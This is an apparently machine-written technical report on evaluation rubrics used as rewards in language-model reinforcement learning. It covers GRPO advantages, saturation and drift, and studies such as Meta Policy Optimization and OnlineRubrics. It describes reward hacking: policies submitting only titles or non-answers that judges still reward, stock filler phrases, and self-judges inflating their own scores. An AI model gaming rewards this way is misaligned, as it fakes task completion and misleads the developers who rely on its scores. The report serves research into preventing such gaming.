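# Evaluation rubrics that language models write and rewrite during training, and how they drift, saturate or are gamed

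## How a rubric becomes a training reward, and why it may be rewritten during training

A rubric is a written list of criteria for scoring a piece of work. Teachers grade essays with rubrics, and developers of large language models have adopted the practice to score the text their models produce. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, trace the idea to educational measurement. They expect the criteria to be written in plain language, explicitly related to one another, and separate enough to check individually.

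Rubrics entered reinforcement learning to score answers that a short program cannot check. In this stage of training, a model produces answers, receives a score for each, and changes so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. A program can score mathematics or code by comparing the result with a known solution or by running tests, but it cannot score advice to a patient or a short story this way. Wolfe's *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* reviews an approach that splits "a good answer" into small items and has a second language model check them. That model makes mistakes too, and Wolfe lists several known biases, including favoring long answers and favoring text it wrote itself.

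### Policy, rubric writer and judge

Such a system has three roles. The policy is the model being trained, and it produces the answers. The rubric writer produces the criteria, and the judge scores each answer against them. One model can fill more than one role.

Training always changes the policy's weights, but developers choose whether the rubric, its writer and the judge change too. In the simplest arrangement, a rubric writer produces all the criteria before training starts, and they stay fixed. A writer with frozen weights can still revise a rubric during the run if someone shows it recent answers. Developers can also train the writer, so that the way it writes criteria changes along with the policy. They can train the judge as well, in which case it may reach a different verdict on the same answer under the same criterion. When the policy and the writer or judge each change in response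 to the other, the process is called co-evolution.

### One medical question, scored

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used the simple arrangement. GPT-4o wrote a rubric for each of about 20,000 medical questions, working from a reference answer. One question is how much sodium bicarbonate a 50-year-old, 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents (mEq). In the reference answer, the recommended initial dose is only about 150 mEq, because rapid correction has its own risks.

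The table shows a shortened version of the rubric and the weight the team assigned to each label in training. The last column shows the marks for an invented answer that does the calculation and gives the right dose but explains little.

| Criterion | Label | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | Essential | 1.0 | yes |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | Essential | 1.0 | yes |
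| Explains why the first correction is only partial | Important | 0.7 | no |
| Shows the calculation step by step | Important | 0.7 | yes |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | Important | 0.7 | yes |
| Interprets the base deficit as severe acidosis | Optional | 0.3 | no |
| Mentions the risk of overcorrection | Pitfall | 0.9 | no |

The score is the weight of the criteria met, divided by the total weight:

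score = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here w is a criterion's weight, and c is 1 if the judge finds the criterion met and 0 if not. The invented answer earns 3.4 of 5.3 points, or 0.64. Dividing by the total makes scores comparable between questions with long and short rubrics.

The weights are a matter of judgment. The dataset itself lists them as 5, 5, 4, 3, 3, 2 and −1, where the −1 is a penalty for the pitfall. With these weights, the same answer scores 15/21, or 0.71, and a perfect answer would score 22/21. For training, the team reworded pitfalls as positive statements, which keeps every score between 0 and 1.

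A weighted sum also gives partial credit where a doctor might give none. An answer that recommends the full 780 mEq within four hours would still earn 1.7 points for the formula and the patient's data, a score of 0.32. A lenient judge could raise that to 0.45 by also giving credit for showing the calculation, even though that criterion asks for the adjusted dose as well.

Gunjal and colleagues call this explicit aggregation. In their implicit version, the judge reads the whole rubric and returns one rating from 1 to 10. The implicit version did better when they trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with GPT-4o-mini as judge. On HealthBench, a benchmark of clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, it scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than training with a plain 1–10 rating. GPT-4o-mini also graded that comparison, so some of the gain may be specific to that judge.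 The gain was 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test graded largely by an answer key.

### From scores to updates

A score of 0.64 means nothing to the policy by itself. Gunjal and colleagues, like many others who train on rubrics, used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces to a paper on the model DeepSeekMath. The policy answers the same prompt several times, and the judge scores each answer in this group. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each answer:

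advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

A positive advantage makes the answer more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. Groups usually contain eight or sixteen answers, but four are enough to show the arithmetic. The standard deviation here is the population form, as in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026).

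| Scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.224 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.087 | 0.58, 0.58, 0.58, −1.73 |

The model learns only from score differences within a group of answers, because training subtracts the group's mean from each score. If four answers all get a perfect score, or all get 0.3, the model learns nothing from them. A criterion that every answer meets also has no effect, because it adds the same amount to every score and subtracting the mean removes it.

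Unanimous results also quickly become more common as the policy's pass rate rises towards 1. For a single pass-or-fail criterion, Bay and Yearick give the chance that all G answers pass or all fail as pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ, where p is the pass rate. With eight answers, that chance is under 1% at a pass rate of 0.5, 43% at 0.9 and 66% at 0.95.

The group with one score of 0.8 is more troublesome than the unanimous one. If the fourth answer really has a flaw, it should get a large negative advantage. But if the judge misread it, training pushes the policy away from a good answer, and harder than it pushed against the worst answer in the first row. The size of the error doesn't matter, since a score of 0.98 instead of 0.8 would produce exactly the same advantages. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that in the extreme case of two answers, dividing by the standard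 deviation preserves only the sign of the difference between their scores. In Bay and Yearick's formula for the length of an update, a group split three to one has a factor of 0.43, compared with 0.50 for an even split between right and wrong.

In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), a judge's repeated verdicts on the same answer and criterion agreed about 95% of the time overall, and about 89% of the time on criteria that some answers passed and others failed. Agreement on nearly saturated criteria should therefore be higher than average. But even if only 1% of verdicts on those criteria were wrong, 43% of groups of eight answers checked on seven criteria would contain at least one error among their 56 verdicts. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) expresses the score gap between answers that GRPO uses as the true gap plus the judge's noise. When all the answers become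 good, the true gap shrinks, but the noise may not shrink with it.

*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), which studies models that recommend items to people, shows that one respondent's vote out of 40 can receive the same advantage as the agreement of all 40. One run with this scaling diverged after about 850 steps, but another, on a different model and with a length control, trained normally. The paper treats the amplification as a worst case. Two variants handle such groups differently. Dr. GRPO drops the division, so the advantages in the last row become 0.05 and −0.15. DAPO discards unanimous groups but would keep the group with the single 0.8. Neither variant can recover differences in quality that the rubric no longer captures.

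### The case for rewriting

A rubric fixed in advance has to suit a model whose answers will change during training. Early on, it may be too strict. If no answer meets a criterion, all of them score zero on it, and the policy gets no signal about which came closest. Later, the rubric may be too easy. In the training runs reported in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026), when all the answers in a group got the same score, it was almost always because they met every criterion and rarely because they failed every one, so rubrics that are too easy look like the more pressing problem.

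A fixed rubric can also miss habits that appear only during training. For example, a policy might start citing guidelines that do not exist, which the rubric's writer had no reason to forbid in advance. The evidence comes from a related setting, in which an agent's harness (the software around the model) was changed repeatedly while the model's weights stayed the same. *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) found that a fixed rubric still supported progress on the tasks used for tuning but covered fewer and fewer of the agent's current failures, while a rubric revised in each round kept most of its coverage.

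In *RARE*, Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested the argument more directly by training a four-billion-parameter model to write video scripts. They call a criterion saturated when every answer in the group gets full marks on it. When a rubric was first revised, they split the run into two branches that started from the same checkpoint and saw the same data in the same order. One branch kept the old rubric and the other switched to the revised one. After five steps, the branch with the revised rubric scored 0.12 points higher on a 100-point scale of script quality, and after twenty steps it scored 0.79 points higher. The comparison is well controlled, but the effect is small and comes from only one pair of branches for each of three types of video. GPT-5.4 both wrote the revisions and scored the scripts, so the revisions and the scores may reflect the same preferences.

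Their full method revises each question's rubric separately, replacing up to three saturated criteria at a time and keeping the rest. Over four training runs, its best version beat fixed rubrics by 3.82 points on average. But rewriting does not guarantee an improvement, since two rewriting methods from earlier work, which the team adapted to the same task, ended slightly below their fixed counterparts.

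A rewritten rubric also becomes less useful as training continues. Tian and colleagues followed 940 revisions from the first half of training. The answers that had prompted a revision had room to improve on the new criteria in 73% of cases, compared with 43% for fresh answers at the end of training. Scores on the old criteria stayed high, at 0.957 on average, so the policy had not lost what it learned earlier as it learned to meet the new criteria.

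Rewriting a rubric during training changes what its scores measure. A score of 0.8 under last week's rubric isn't equivalent to 0.8 under today's, so a training curve that combines them shows little about quality. Anyone who changes the criteria also needs a separate test that stays fixed, so that results from different points in training can be compared.

Changing the criteria is not in itself a fault, however, since people do it too. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners build automatic checks for a model that picked out well-known names from tweets. Five of them wanted to add criteria when they met new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two first required every extracted item to be a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they wanted to require only that most were. "I think it's hard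 to know until you see it," one participant said. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift and compare it to teachers adjusting a grading scheme halfway through a pile of papers. They doubt that more time would have settled the criteria.

In the proper-noun case, the two participants may have come to understand the task better, or they may have lowered their standard to match what the model was already producing. The study also differs from training because its outputs did not adapt to the graders' criteria, whereas a policy changes in the direction that its rubric rewards.

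### Saturation, drift and gaming

Three things can go wrong with a rubric in use. Imagine a policy that learns to summarise court rulings for lay readers.

**Saturation** occurs when nearly all answers get the same high score, so the rubric no longer guides training. Suppose a rubric checks whether a summary names the winning side, the court and the remedy. If every summary names all three after a few hundred steps, the summaries may be good, but the rubric cannot improve them further.

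**Drift** happens when the criteria, or the way a judge applies them, move away from the quality they were meant to measure. Suppose a criterion for summaries of court rulings is "explains the court's reasons in everyday words". The rubric writer compares recent answers, finds that the higher-scoring ones quote the ruling, and changes the criterion to "quotes the passage that gives the court's reasons". A summary that gets full marks is now less useful to a reader who cannot follow legal prose.

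**Gaming**, also called reward hacking, raises the score without improving the quality. For example, a rubric for summaries of court rulings might give credit for mentioning any dissenting opinion. The policy then learns to end every summary by saying that some judges may have seen the matter differently, and the grading model gives it credit even when the ruling was unanimous.

Saturation, drift and gaming can each lead to the next. When a rubric saturates, a model told to make the scores differ again may rewrite it to reward whatever still separates the answers, often just layout or length, so the rubric drifts. Such features are easy to produce without improving the answer, which makes gaming more likely. Once every answer has them, the scores are equal again and the rubric has saturated a second time, though the answers may now be worse. Training needs a rubric that discriminates, meaning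 that it gives different answers different scores, but discrimination does not show that the better answer gets the higher score.

Gaming can also cause drift. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, count it among the causes because once the policy has learned to satisfy a criterion's wording but not its intent, the criterion no longer means in practice what it did at the start. The other causes they list are shifts in the policy's answers and changes in a judge that is also being trained. They define drift more broadly than this report does above, and include deliberately sharpening vague criteria, which can be an improvement. The forms of gaming they list are padding, sacrificing one quality for another (such as refusing every request to score well on safety), and repeating the rubric's keywords. Later experiments in medicine and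 science have measured such gaming.

### A measure of drift and its blind spot

Shan and Shao also propose a way to put a number on drift. Someone sets aside a fixed and varied collection of answers, has the judge score them on a criterion at the start of training, and repeats the scoring at a later step t:

drift at step t = 1 − correlation(scores at step t, original scores)

The result is 0 if the judge still ranks the fixed answers as it did at first, about 1 if the old and new scores are unrelated, and 2 if the order has reversed. Shan and Shao suggest using a rank correlation and setting a threshold beyond which developers write new criteria or call in human auditors. They say that nobody has yet validated the measure.

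Measuring drift by the correlation between old and new scores misses a uniform shift. Suppose five fixed answers originally scored 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and the judge now gives them 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. Every score has risen by 0.3, but the correlation is perfect, so the measured drift is zero.

GRPO subtracts the group mean, which cancels uniform generosity until scores reach the ceiling. If a judge adds 0.3 to answers worth 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, all three get 1.0 and the reward is saturated. As leniency pushes scores towards that point, the training curve climbs as if the policy were improving. If the fixed answers all reach the ceiling too, the correlation is undefined. The fixed answers also date from before the policy learned to game the scoring, so a judge can rank them perfectly and still give undue credit for the stock remark about dissenting judges.

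Shifts in a judge's severity are large in practice. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve language models grade 977 Brazilian exam essays on a scale of 0 to 1,000. Their correlations with human scores all lay between 0.47 and 0.56, but their average severity differed by up to 219 points. Severity also shifted in all five comparisons between an older and a newer version of a model, by as much as 133 points. Agreement with the human scores changed in four of the five, so a change of judge may seldom go completely unnoticed. But agreement was measured with a weighted kappa, which, unlike a correlation, responds partly to uniform shifts in scores.

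The remedy is to compare the average score on the fixed answers as well as their order. Sunkavalli found that rescoring the same 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five version changes reliably. Detecting the smallest change, a shift of 19 points, took about 100 essays.

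## Rewriting an essay rubric as the writer improves: Meta Policy Optimization

In 2024, several teams had language models judge their own work under fixed criteria. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, to both write and judge answers. The model wrote four answers to each prompt and scored each one three times, under a fixed prompt that awards one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. The best and worst answers formed a pair, and training with direct preference optimisation (DPO) made the model more likely to write the higher-scoring one. The updated model then wrote and judged the answers for the next round, so its judging could change between rounds even though the wording of the rubric stayed the same.

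From the first model in the series to the third, the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 10% to 20%, and agreement with human rankings of answer pairs rose from 78.7% to 81.7%. The average answer also grew from 1,092 to 2,552 characters, and Yuan and colleagues warn that length may account for some of the wins. They leave open whether such a model would learn to game its own scores. The wording of the judging prompt also mattered a great deal. Before any training as a judge, the model agreed with the human rankings on 65.1% of pairs when it used Yuan and colleagues' prompt, which added up points, but on only 26.6% when it used another five-point prompt, which described levels of quality.

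*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) kept the same five criteria and trained the judging directly. A smaller model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, compared pairs of its own judgments of a single answer, chose the more accurate one, and trained on those choices. Its length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 22.9% to 39.4%, compared with 35.5% without the training on judgments. But the model also became a more lenient judge. After one round of training, it preferred the higher of two differing scores 98% of the time, up from 63%. After two rounds, the average score it gave to answers written by the original model had risen from 4.1 to over 4.7 out of 5. According to the paper, this leniency made the scores saturate sooner and left the judge less able to tell answers apart.

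A model can overrate its own writing even when it isn't being trained. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3.5 graded and revised each of 23 college application essays over five rounds, using a rubric written by people. Three human annotators graded each version under the same rubric. The model and the annotators gave the original essays similar scores, but the model scored its own revisions much higher than the annotators did. In the last round, the human scores fell while the model's held steady. Both kept rising only for grammar and punctuation.

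The gap between the grader's scores and human scores seems to have depended on the conversation between the grader and the reviser. A separate copy of GPT-3.5 that saw one essay at a time gave scores close to the human ones. The gap was also no longer statistically significant when the grader and the reviser saw different amounts of the earlier exchange. The effect was weaker in GPT-4. Pan and colleagues suspect that a shared history leads the grader and the reviser to misread the rubric in the same way.

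### How a revision works

Meta Policy Optimization (MPO) rewrites the judge's rubric but updates only the policy's weights. In *Toward Evaluative Thinking*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) compare the policy to a student, the judge to a junior instructor and the rubric writer to a senior instructor.

The main experiment trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, to write argumentative essays, using about 26,000 instructions from English exams, a persuasion dataset and the Reddit forum Change My View. The judge and the rubric writer were much larger models from the next generation of the same family, with 32 or 72 billion parameters. Training used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older relative of GRPO that compares each answer's reward with a learned prediction instead of a group mean.

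The judge's initial prompt was a few lines of instructions to score each essay from 0 to 5 in whole numbers, concentrating on its "discourse", roughly how the text fits together. The rubric writer revised this prompt after every ten batches of 64 essays, making 40 revisions in one run.

For each revision, the model that rewrites the rubric reads a random sample of recent essays, along with their instructions, the judge's scores and the current rubric. On tasks with known solutions, it sees those too. It then critiques the scoring of each essay, considering whether the score is too high for what the essay achieves, whether the criteria miss something important, and whether the points add up.

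The writer then turns each critique into a complete new rubric. Every criterion gets several levels, each with a point value, a description and an example. The writer may add criteria, describe existing ones in more detail or widen the scale. Each sampled essay leads to its own version, so a last step merges them into one rubric, which the judge uses until the next revision.

The critique instructions encourage severity. They call for checking whether a score is inflated and for strict penalties for severe errors, but not for checking whether a score is too low. The procedure also puts the merged rubric into use without first testing it against the old one.

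### The theory of finer categories

Kim and colleagues explain the benefit of rewriting with a simple mathematical model. Suppose every possible answer s has a true worth r(s), and a rubric sorts answers into categories such as "good", "neutral" and "bad". All the answers in a category get the same reward, equal to their average true worth:

reward for a category = average of r(s) over the answers s in that category

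Suppose four essays have true values of 2, 4, 6 and 8. If the rubric puts them all in one category, "acceptable", each gets the average reward of 5, and the policy cannot learn which are better. If a revision splits them into {2, 4} and {6, 8}, the rewards become 3 and 7. Splitting each pair again gives every essay its true value. In the theory, each new category lies wholly inside an old one, so revisions never erase earlier distinctions.

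The theory assumes this nesting, but a language model's revisions may not satisfy it. Regrouping the essays into {2, 6} and {4, 8}, for example, would give rewards of 4 and 6, so the worst essay would earn as much as the second best. The theory also assumes that each category gets its correct average. In practice, the judge reads the rubric and picks a number, so even a rubric that separates the essays worth 6 and 8 could lead the judge to score the weaker one higher.

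The published rubrics only partly fit the theory. In the run with 32B models in both roles, the rubrics from the first and fortieth revisions have the same six criteria, each with six levels. The levels run from 0 to 5 in the first rubric and from 0 to 10, in steps of two, in the fortieth. The fortieth has longer descriptions, but it adds no categories unless the judge uses the odd numbers in between. Across the essay runs, Kim and colleagues found that most meaningful changes came within the first five to ten revisions.

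A rubric for ethical reasoning fits less well. In its criterion on the use of ethical principles, four of the six levels contain the same sentence, which describes reasoning that mentions principles without explaining how they apply. The judge has to tell these levels apart by phrases such as "some accuracy" and "limited accuracy". Nineteen further revisions did not remove the repetition.

Another run on the essay task ended with nine criteria worth 125 points in total. The largest rewards evidence and counterarguments, and so do two smaller ones, so an essay can earn credit twice for the same paragraph. Only two criteria, worth 25 points together, concern structure or coherence, although the initial prompt told the judge to concentrate on discourse. This would count as drift if the developers mainly wanted well-organised essays, but the broader rubric may be closer to what most readers want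 from an argument.

### Rising rewards and stricter rubrics

In all four MPO runs on essays, the reward rises during training, but much of the increase comes from a higher maximum score. An essay that earns 80% of the available points gets 4 when the maximum is 5 and 100 when the maximum is 125. Kim and colleagues therefore also plot the reward as a share of the maximum, and they warn that differences in reward between models may not match differences in essay quality.

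The policy nevertheless trained on the raw points. Kim and colleagues chose them because a wider scale amplifies differences between essays, and they concede that this departs slightly from their theory. Using raw points also complicates the comparison with fixed rubrics. PPO usually includes a penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point, and multiplying the points by 25 weakens that penalty relative to the reward unless the penalty is rescaled too. No run in the study changes the criteria while holding the scale constant, so it is hard to separate the effect of better criteria from that of a larger reward.

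Scoring the same essays under several versions of a rubric separates changes in the essays from changes in the standard. Kim and colleagues did this with essays that the policy wrote for 1,000 test instructions at successive points in one run. They scored the essays under the initial prompt and six of its revisions, the last being the fortieth, and expressed each score as a share of the maximum. Essays from later in training generally scored higher under a given version, but any given set of essays generally scored lower under later versions.

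The rise in scores under a single version of the rubric is better evidence of improvement than the training curve. But a language model still assigns those scores using a rubric from the same training run, so they don't replace an independent evaluation.

The lower scores under later versions show only that those rubrics are more severe, which the rubric writer's instructions encourage. Kim and colleagues take the lower scores as a sign that the later rubrics catch subtler flaws, but a rubric that took off points at random would lower the average too. Testing whether the later versions are more accurate would require comparing how each version ranks the essays with how people rank them.

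*EvoRS* (2026) argues that developers need to check a reward on answers the policy produces during training, as Kim and colleagues did here. But an average over 1,000 instructions does not show whether a rubric can distinguish between essays on the same subject.

### The essay results

For the final comparison, each model wrote essays on 4,096 new instructions, and GPT-4o chose the better of two essays in thousands of match-ups. Kim and colleagues converted the results into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. A model gains points when it wins, and more of them if its opponent has a higher rating. On the usual scale, a model with a 100-point lead is expected to win about 64% of match-ups.

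The expert rubric came from a 2012 competition in automated essay scoring. A tool called AutoPrompt used GPT-4o to refine the wording of the automatically tuned prompt before training. The 72B model wrote the rubrics for the two MPO models in the table.

| Prompt or rubric used in training | Rating with 32B judge | Rating with 72B judge |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten during training (MPO) | 1168 | 1244 |
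| Initial prompt | 984 | 1111 |
| Expert rubric | 1084 | 706 |
| Automatically tuned prompt | 970 | 1050 |
| None (untrained model) | 794 | 889 |

With the 72B judge, MPO leads the initial prompt by 133 points, which corresponds to winning about 68% of match-ups, and the tuned prompt by 194 points, or about 75%. Ratings cannot be compared across columns because each column averages 1,000. The standard deviations were between 7 and 17 points, but they seem to describe repeated rounds of match-ups between the same models. They do not show how much the result would vary across training runs.

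The baselines also leave some doubt about what caused the gain. The initial prompt contains no detailed criteria, whereas MPO's rubric had several criteria with worked examples after a single revision. The tuned prompt reserves its top score for a memorable voice and an engaging narrative, which suits a short story better than an argument. The study has no run that uses the rubric from the first or fortieth revision unchanged throughout, which would be a more telling comparison. Since later revisions changed little, much of the advantage could come from having a detailed rubric early in training. The video-script experiment by Tian and colleagues did more to isolate the effect of rewriting, and it found only a small gain.

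A separate comparison tested the four combinations of rubric writer and judge sizes. Ratings rose more with a larger rubric writer than with a larger judge, although Kim and colleagues conclude that the judge's size mattered most. Replacing a 32B rubric writer with a 72B one added 32 points with the smaller judge and 52 with the larger. Replacing the smaller judge with the larger one added 12 points with the 32B writer and 32 with the 72B writer. A difference of 12 points is close to the noise in the ratings.

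Pairwise ratings can also miss repetition across many essays, because the referee sees only two at a time. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), one configuration with a high Elo rating opened 94% of its answers with the same line. Kim and colleagues do not report checking their essays for this kind of repetition.

### Titles without essays

Among the fixed prompts, the expert rubric produced the best model with the 32B judge and the worst with the 72B judge. With the 72B judge, the policy often wrote only a title instead of an essay, such as "Robots and the Future of Humanity: A Dilemma of Progress and Responsibility". The judge still often gave these titles 4 or 5 out of 5. GPT-4o rated the model trained with this judge well below the untrained one.

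The rubric did address such answers, in a closing note that a paper of two or three sentences can get at most 2 points. The note follows the criterion on grammar and mechanics, so a judge could take it to apply only to that criterion. Even so, the fault seems to lie at least partly in how the judge applied the rubric, and a longer list of criteria might not have helped.

Kim and colleagues repeated this run twice with the same random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training, and it failed both times. The failure is therefore reproducible with that seed, but we don't know how often the expert rubric would fail with others.

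Gaming also occurred in the runs with rewriting, where the policy at times answered in Chinese, wrote only a title or stopped after a few words. Kim and colleagues say that the revisions identified and corrected these problems. In their one detailed example, the policy had to write an essay of no more than 350 words arguing that the US Drug Enforcement Agency does more harm than good. It replied, "I'm ready when you are. Please provide the essay instruction," and the judge gave this 3 out of 5.

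The rubric writer wrote in its critique that the policy had produced no essay, and recommended 0 points for following the task, relevance and argument. It then proposed a criterion worth up to 10 points, under which an essay had to meet the required word count to reach the top level and would get 0 if it fell far short. If the judge applies such a criterion, a reply with no essay scores much lower than even a weak essay, so training pushes the policy back towards writing essays.

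The critique is clearly right, but the proposed remedy looks weaker. The instruction sets a maximum length and no minimum, so it is unclear what word count the policy had failed to meet. The proposed criterion was also written before the merging step, and the clause on length does not appear in the fortieth rubric of the run with 32B models, although the example may come from a different run. Kim and colleagues don't report how often such replies occurred before and after a revision. Their best evidence that rewriting stopped the gaming is indirect, namely that GPT-4o preferred the essays of the models trained with MPO.

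### When the referee and the reference disagree

The essay ratings depend on GPT-4o alone, but three other tasks in the study had human-made references. In these, 32B models served as both judge and rubric writer. One task was to summarise bills from the US Congress and the California legislature, and its rubric went through 29 revisions. Kim and colleagues compared the summaries with human-written ones using ROUGE-1, which counts shared single words, and ROUGE-2, which counts shared pairs of neighbouring words. GPT-4o also rated the summaries in match-ups.

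| Prompt or rubric used in training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten during training (MPO) | 48.00 | 24.96 | 1079 |
| Automatically tuned prompt | 45.92 | 21.98 | 1149 |
| Initial prompt | 45.97 | 23.57 | 953 |
| None (untrained model) | 41.85 | 20.83 | 819 |

MPO scored highest on ROUGE, but GPT-4o rated the model trained with the tuned prompt higher, by a margin that corresponds to winning about 60% of match-ups. Kim and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o favours summaries from models trained with a rubric it helped to write, but say this needs testing. The essay results do not support this explanation. GPT-4o had tuned a prompt for that task too, yet it rated the resulting models below both MPO's and those trained with the initial prompt.

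ROUGE cannot show which summaries are better either. It measures word overlap with the reference, so a summary that gets the bill wrong can still score high, and a good paraphrase may score low. MPO's summaries may cover more of what the human summaries mention while the others read better, but neither measure tests that directly.

In the ethical task, the policy had to decide who was in the wrong in stories from Reddit. Its reward depended on how the judge rated its reasoning, and training did not use the community's verdicts. The MPO model agreed with those verdicts in 68.6% of 4,736 test cases, compared with 63.8% for the initial prompt and 58.7% for the tuned one. This is the study's clearest gain on a measure that does not depend on a language model.

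After twenty revisions, however, every level of the rubric behind that gain, from 0 to 5, includes the verdict "right", apparently because the sampled story about a GPS app had that answer. After the first revision, the examples all had the verdict "wrong". The verdicts in the dataset are unbalanced, so a rubric that nudged the policy towards the more common one could raise accuracy without improving its reasoning. Separate accuracy figures for each verdict would help rule this out.

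On competition mathematics, MPO reached 50.4%, against 48.8% for the initial prompt and 49.3% for the tuned one. The lead over the initial prompt is 81 of 5,056 problems, which could plausibly be due to chance. Rewriting the rubric also had less room to help, because about half the rewards came from checking the final answer against a known solution and because, as Kim and colleagues suggest, general guidelines add little when each problem depends on its own chain of steps.

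### What the outer loop optimises

Kim and colleagues present MPO as a form of meta-learning, or learning how to learn. In the strict sense, meta-learning involves two nested problems. In *Bilevel Programming for Hyperparameter Optimization and Meta-Learning* (2018), the inner problem fits a model to the training data for each of many tasks. The outer problem adjusts settings that all the tasks share, so that the fitted models make fewer errors on separate validation data. The goal is a way of learning that also works on new tasks.

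MPO has a similar structure, with many policy updates inside each cycle of rewriting, but its outer loop has no measured objective. The rubric writer is instructed to make the rubric more comprehensive and accurate, and MPO uses the result without measuring whether the change helped or comparing the new rubric with alternatives. People wrote these instructions in advance. The same ones are used for essays, bills and ethical stories, and nothing that happens on one task improves them for the next. The "meta" in the name better fits metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking, which Kim and colleagues also cite as an inspiration.

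A strict version would need a measure of success from outside the rubric. Developers could train a copy of the policy on each of several candidate rubrics, have people rate the essays each copy writes for new prompts, and keep the rubric that led to the highest-rated essays. To learn across tasks, they could tune the rubric writer's instructions on essays and summaries, then test those instructions on ethical reasoning. Either approach would take a lot of compute, because every measurement requires a training run.

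One of the study's own baselines comes closer to this than MPO does. It is an essay prompt that some of the same researchers had tuned by hand in earlier work, over more than 60 training runs with the same small model. In effect, they ran the outer loop themselves, watching for gaming and adjusting the criteria to agree better with human scores.

MPO still beat the hand-tuned prompt in a single run with each judge. It was rated higher by 1064 to 1003 with a 72B judge and by 1039 to 894 with a 32B judge, which corresponds to winning about 59% and 70% of match-ups. This is a strong result for saving labour but weaker evidence about rubric quality, because the hand-tuned prompt scores only flow, organisation and balance, while MPO's rubrics also cover evidence, counterarguments and language. GPT-4o may have rewarded that wider coverage, and the ratings do not show which model did better on the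 qualities the hand-tuned prompt was meant to improve.

An outer loop with a validation test could also catch criteria that fit the sampled answers too closely. *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks* (2020) describes a related problem called meta-overfitting, in which what a system learns from its training tasks fails to carry over to new ones. MPO's rubrics show a version of this within a single task. In one final essay rubric, the example of a score of zero is an essay that wrongly calls CEMEX, a cement company, a major sugar producer. The final rubric for summarizing bills lists a rule about counting provisional ballots among the details a faithful summary should include. A judge that took this literally would mark down a good summary of a farming bill.

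*MetaRubric* (2026) uses more measurement in the outer loop. It keeps the rubric fixed during each stage of training, then adapts it using the policy's recent answers and a set of held-out cases. It gives more weight to groups of criteria that the policy fails more often, and a separate step clarifies ambiguous wording without changing the core meaning. This ties the changes to observed errors and limits how much the criteria can change. But a high failure rate can also mean that a criterion is badly written, in which case the extra weight would make the problem worse.

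## Adding criteria found by comparing answers: OnlineRubrics, DR Tulu and EvoRubric

MPO replaces the whole rubric at each revision and uses the new one for every essay. OnlineRubrics, DR Tulu and EvoRubric give each question its own rubric. During training, a language model compares the policy's recent answers and adds criteria for differences that the rubric misses. The original criteria stay, so a bad addition can distort a rubric without replacing it.

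### From two answers to a new criterion

Rubrics written by people tend to describe a good answer and list few faults. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the question of how to test for carbon dioxide in a reaction. The rubric's only criterion, worth 9 points, is that the answer mentions limewater turning milky. Two answers mention this and get full marks. One adds that the limewater reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, which Rezaei and colleagues consider useful. The other adds that the calcium carbonate it produces is slightly soluble in acidic conditions, which they consider irrelevant.

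In OnlineRubrics, the policy and a control policy both answer each question. The control is either the model before training or the policy from the previous step. A rubric writer with frozen weights, o3-mini, reads one answer from each, along with the existing rubric. It lists the differences that the rubric does not cover and turns them into criteria with positive weights. Its prompt also includes an instruction to look for answers that exploit loopholes. After eight comparisons, a second prompt merges overlapping criteria, leaving about eight criteria. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, then scores the policy's answers on the old and new criteria together.

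Suppose the writer adds a criterion worth 3 points, "avoids details that do not help with the test". The first limewater answer now scores 12/12 and the second 9/12, or 0.75. In a group of two, their advantages change from 0 and 0 to 1 and −1, and would do the same if the new criterion were worth only 1 point. When the old criteria no longer separate the answers, a single new criterion determines the whole update, whatever its weight.

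That makes mistakes harmful, and the limewater example contains one. The mistake is the claim that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, when sulfur dioxide also turns limewater milky. A criterion that rewarded this claim would train the policy to repeat a falsehood. The instructions do little to prevent this, because they require the rubric writer to base every criterion on one of the two answers, not on its own knowledge.

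### A bound that assumes correct criteria

Rezaei and colleagues support their method with a bound on the error in the gradient, the direction in which training moves the policy's weights. They suppose that the true quality of an answer is a weighted sum over a complete list of criteria, of which the rubric contains only some. Then

size of the gradient error ≤ S × (|v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₙ|)

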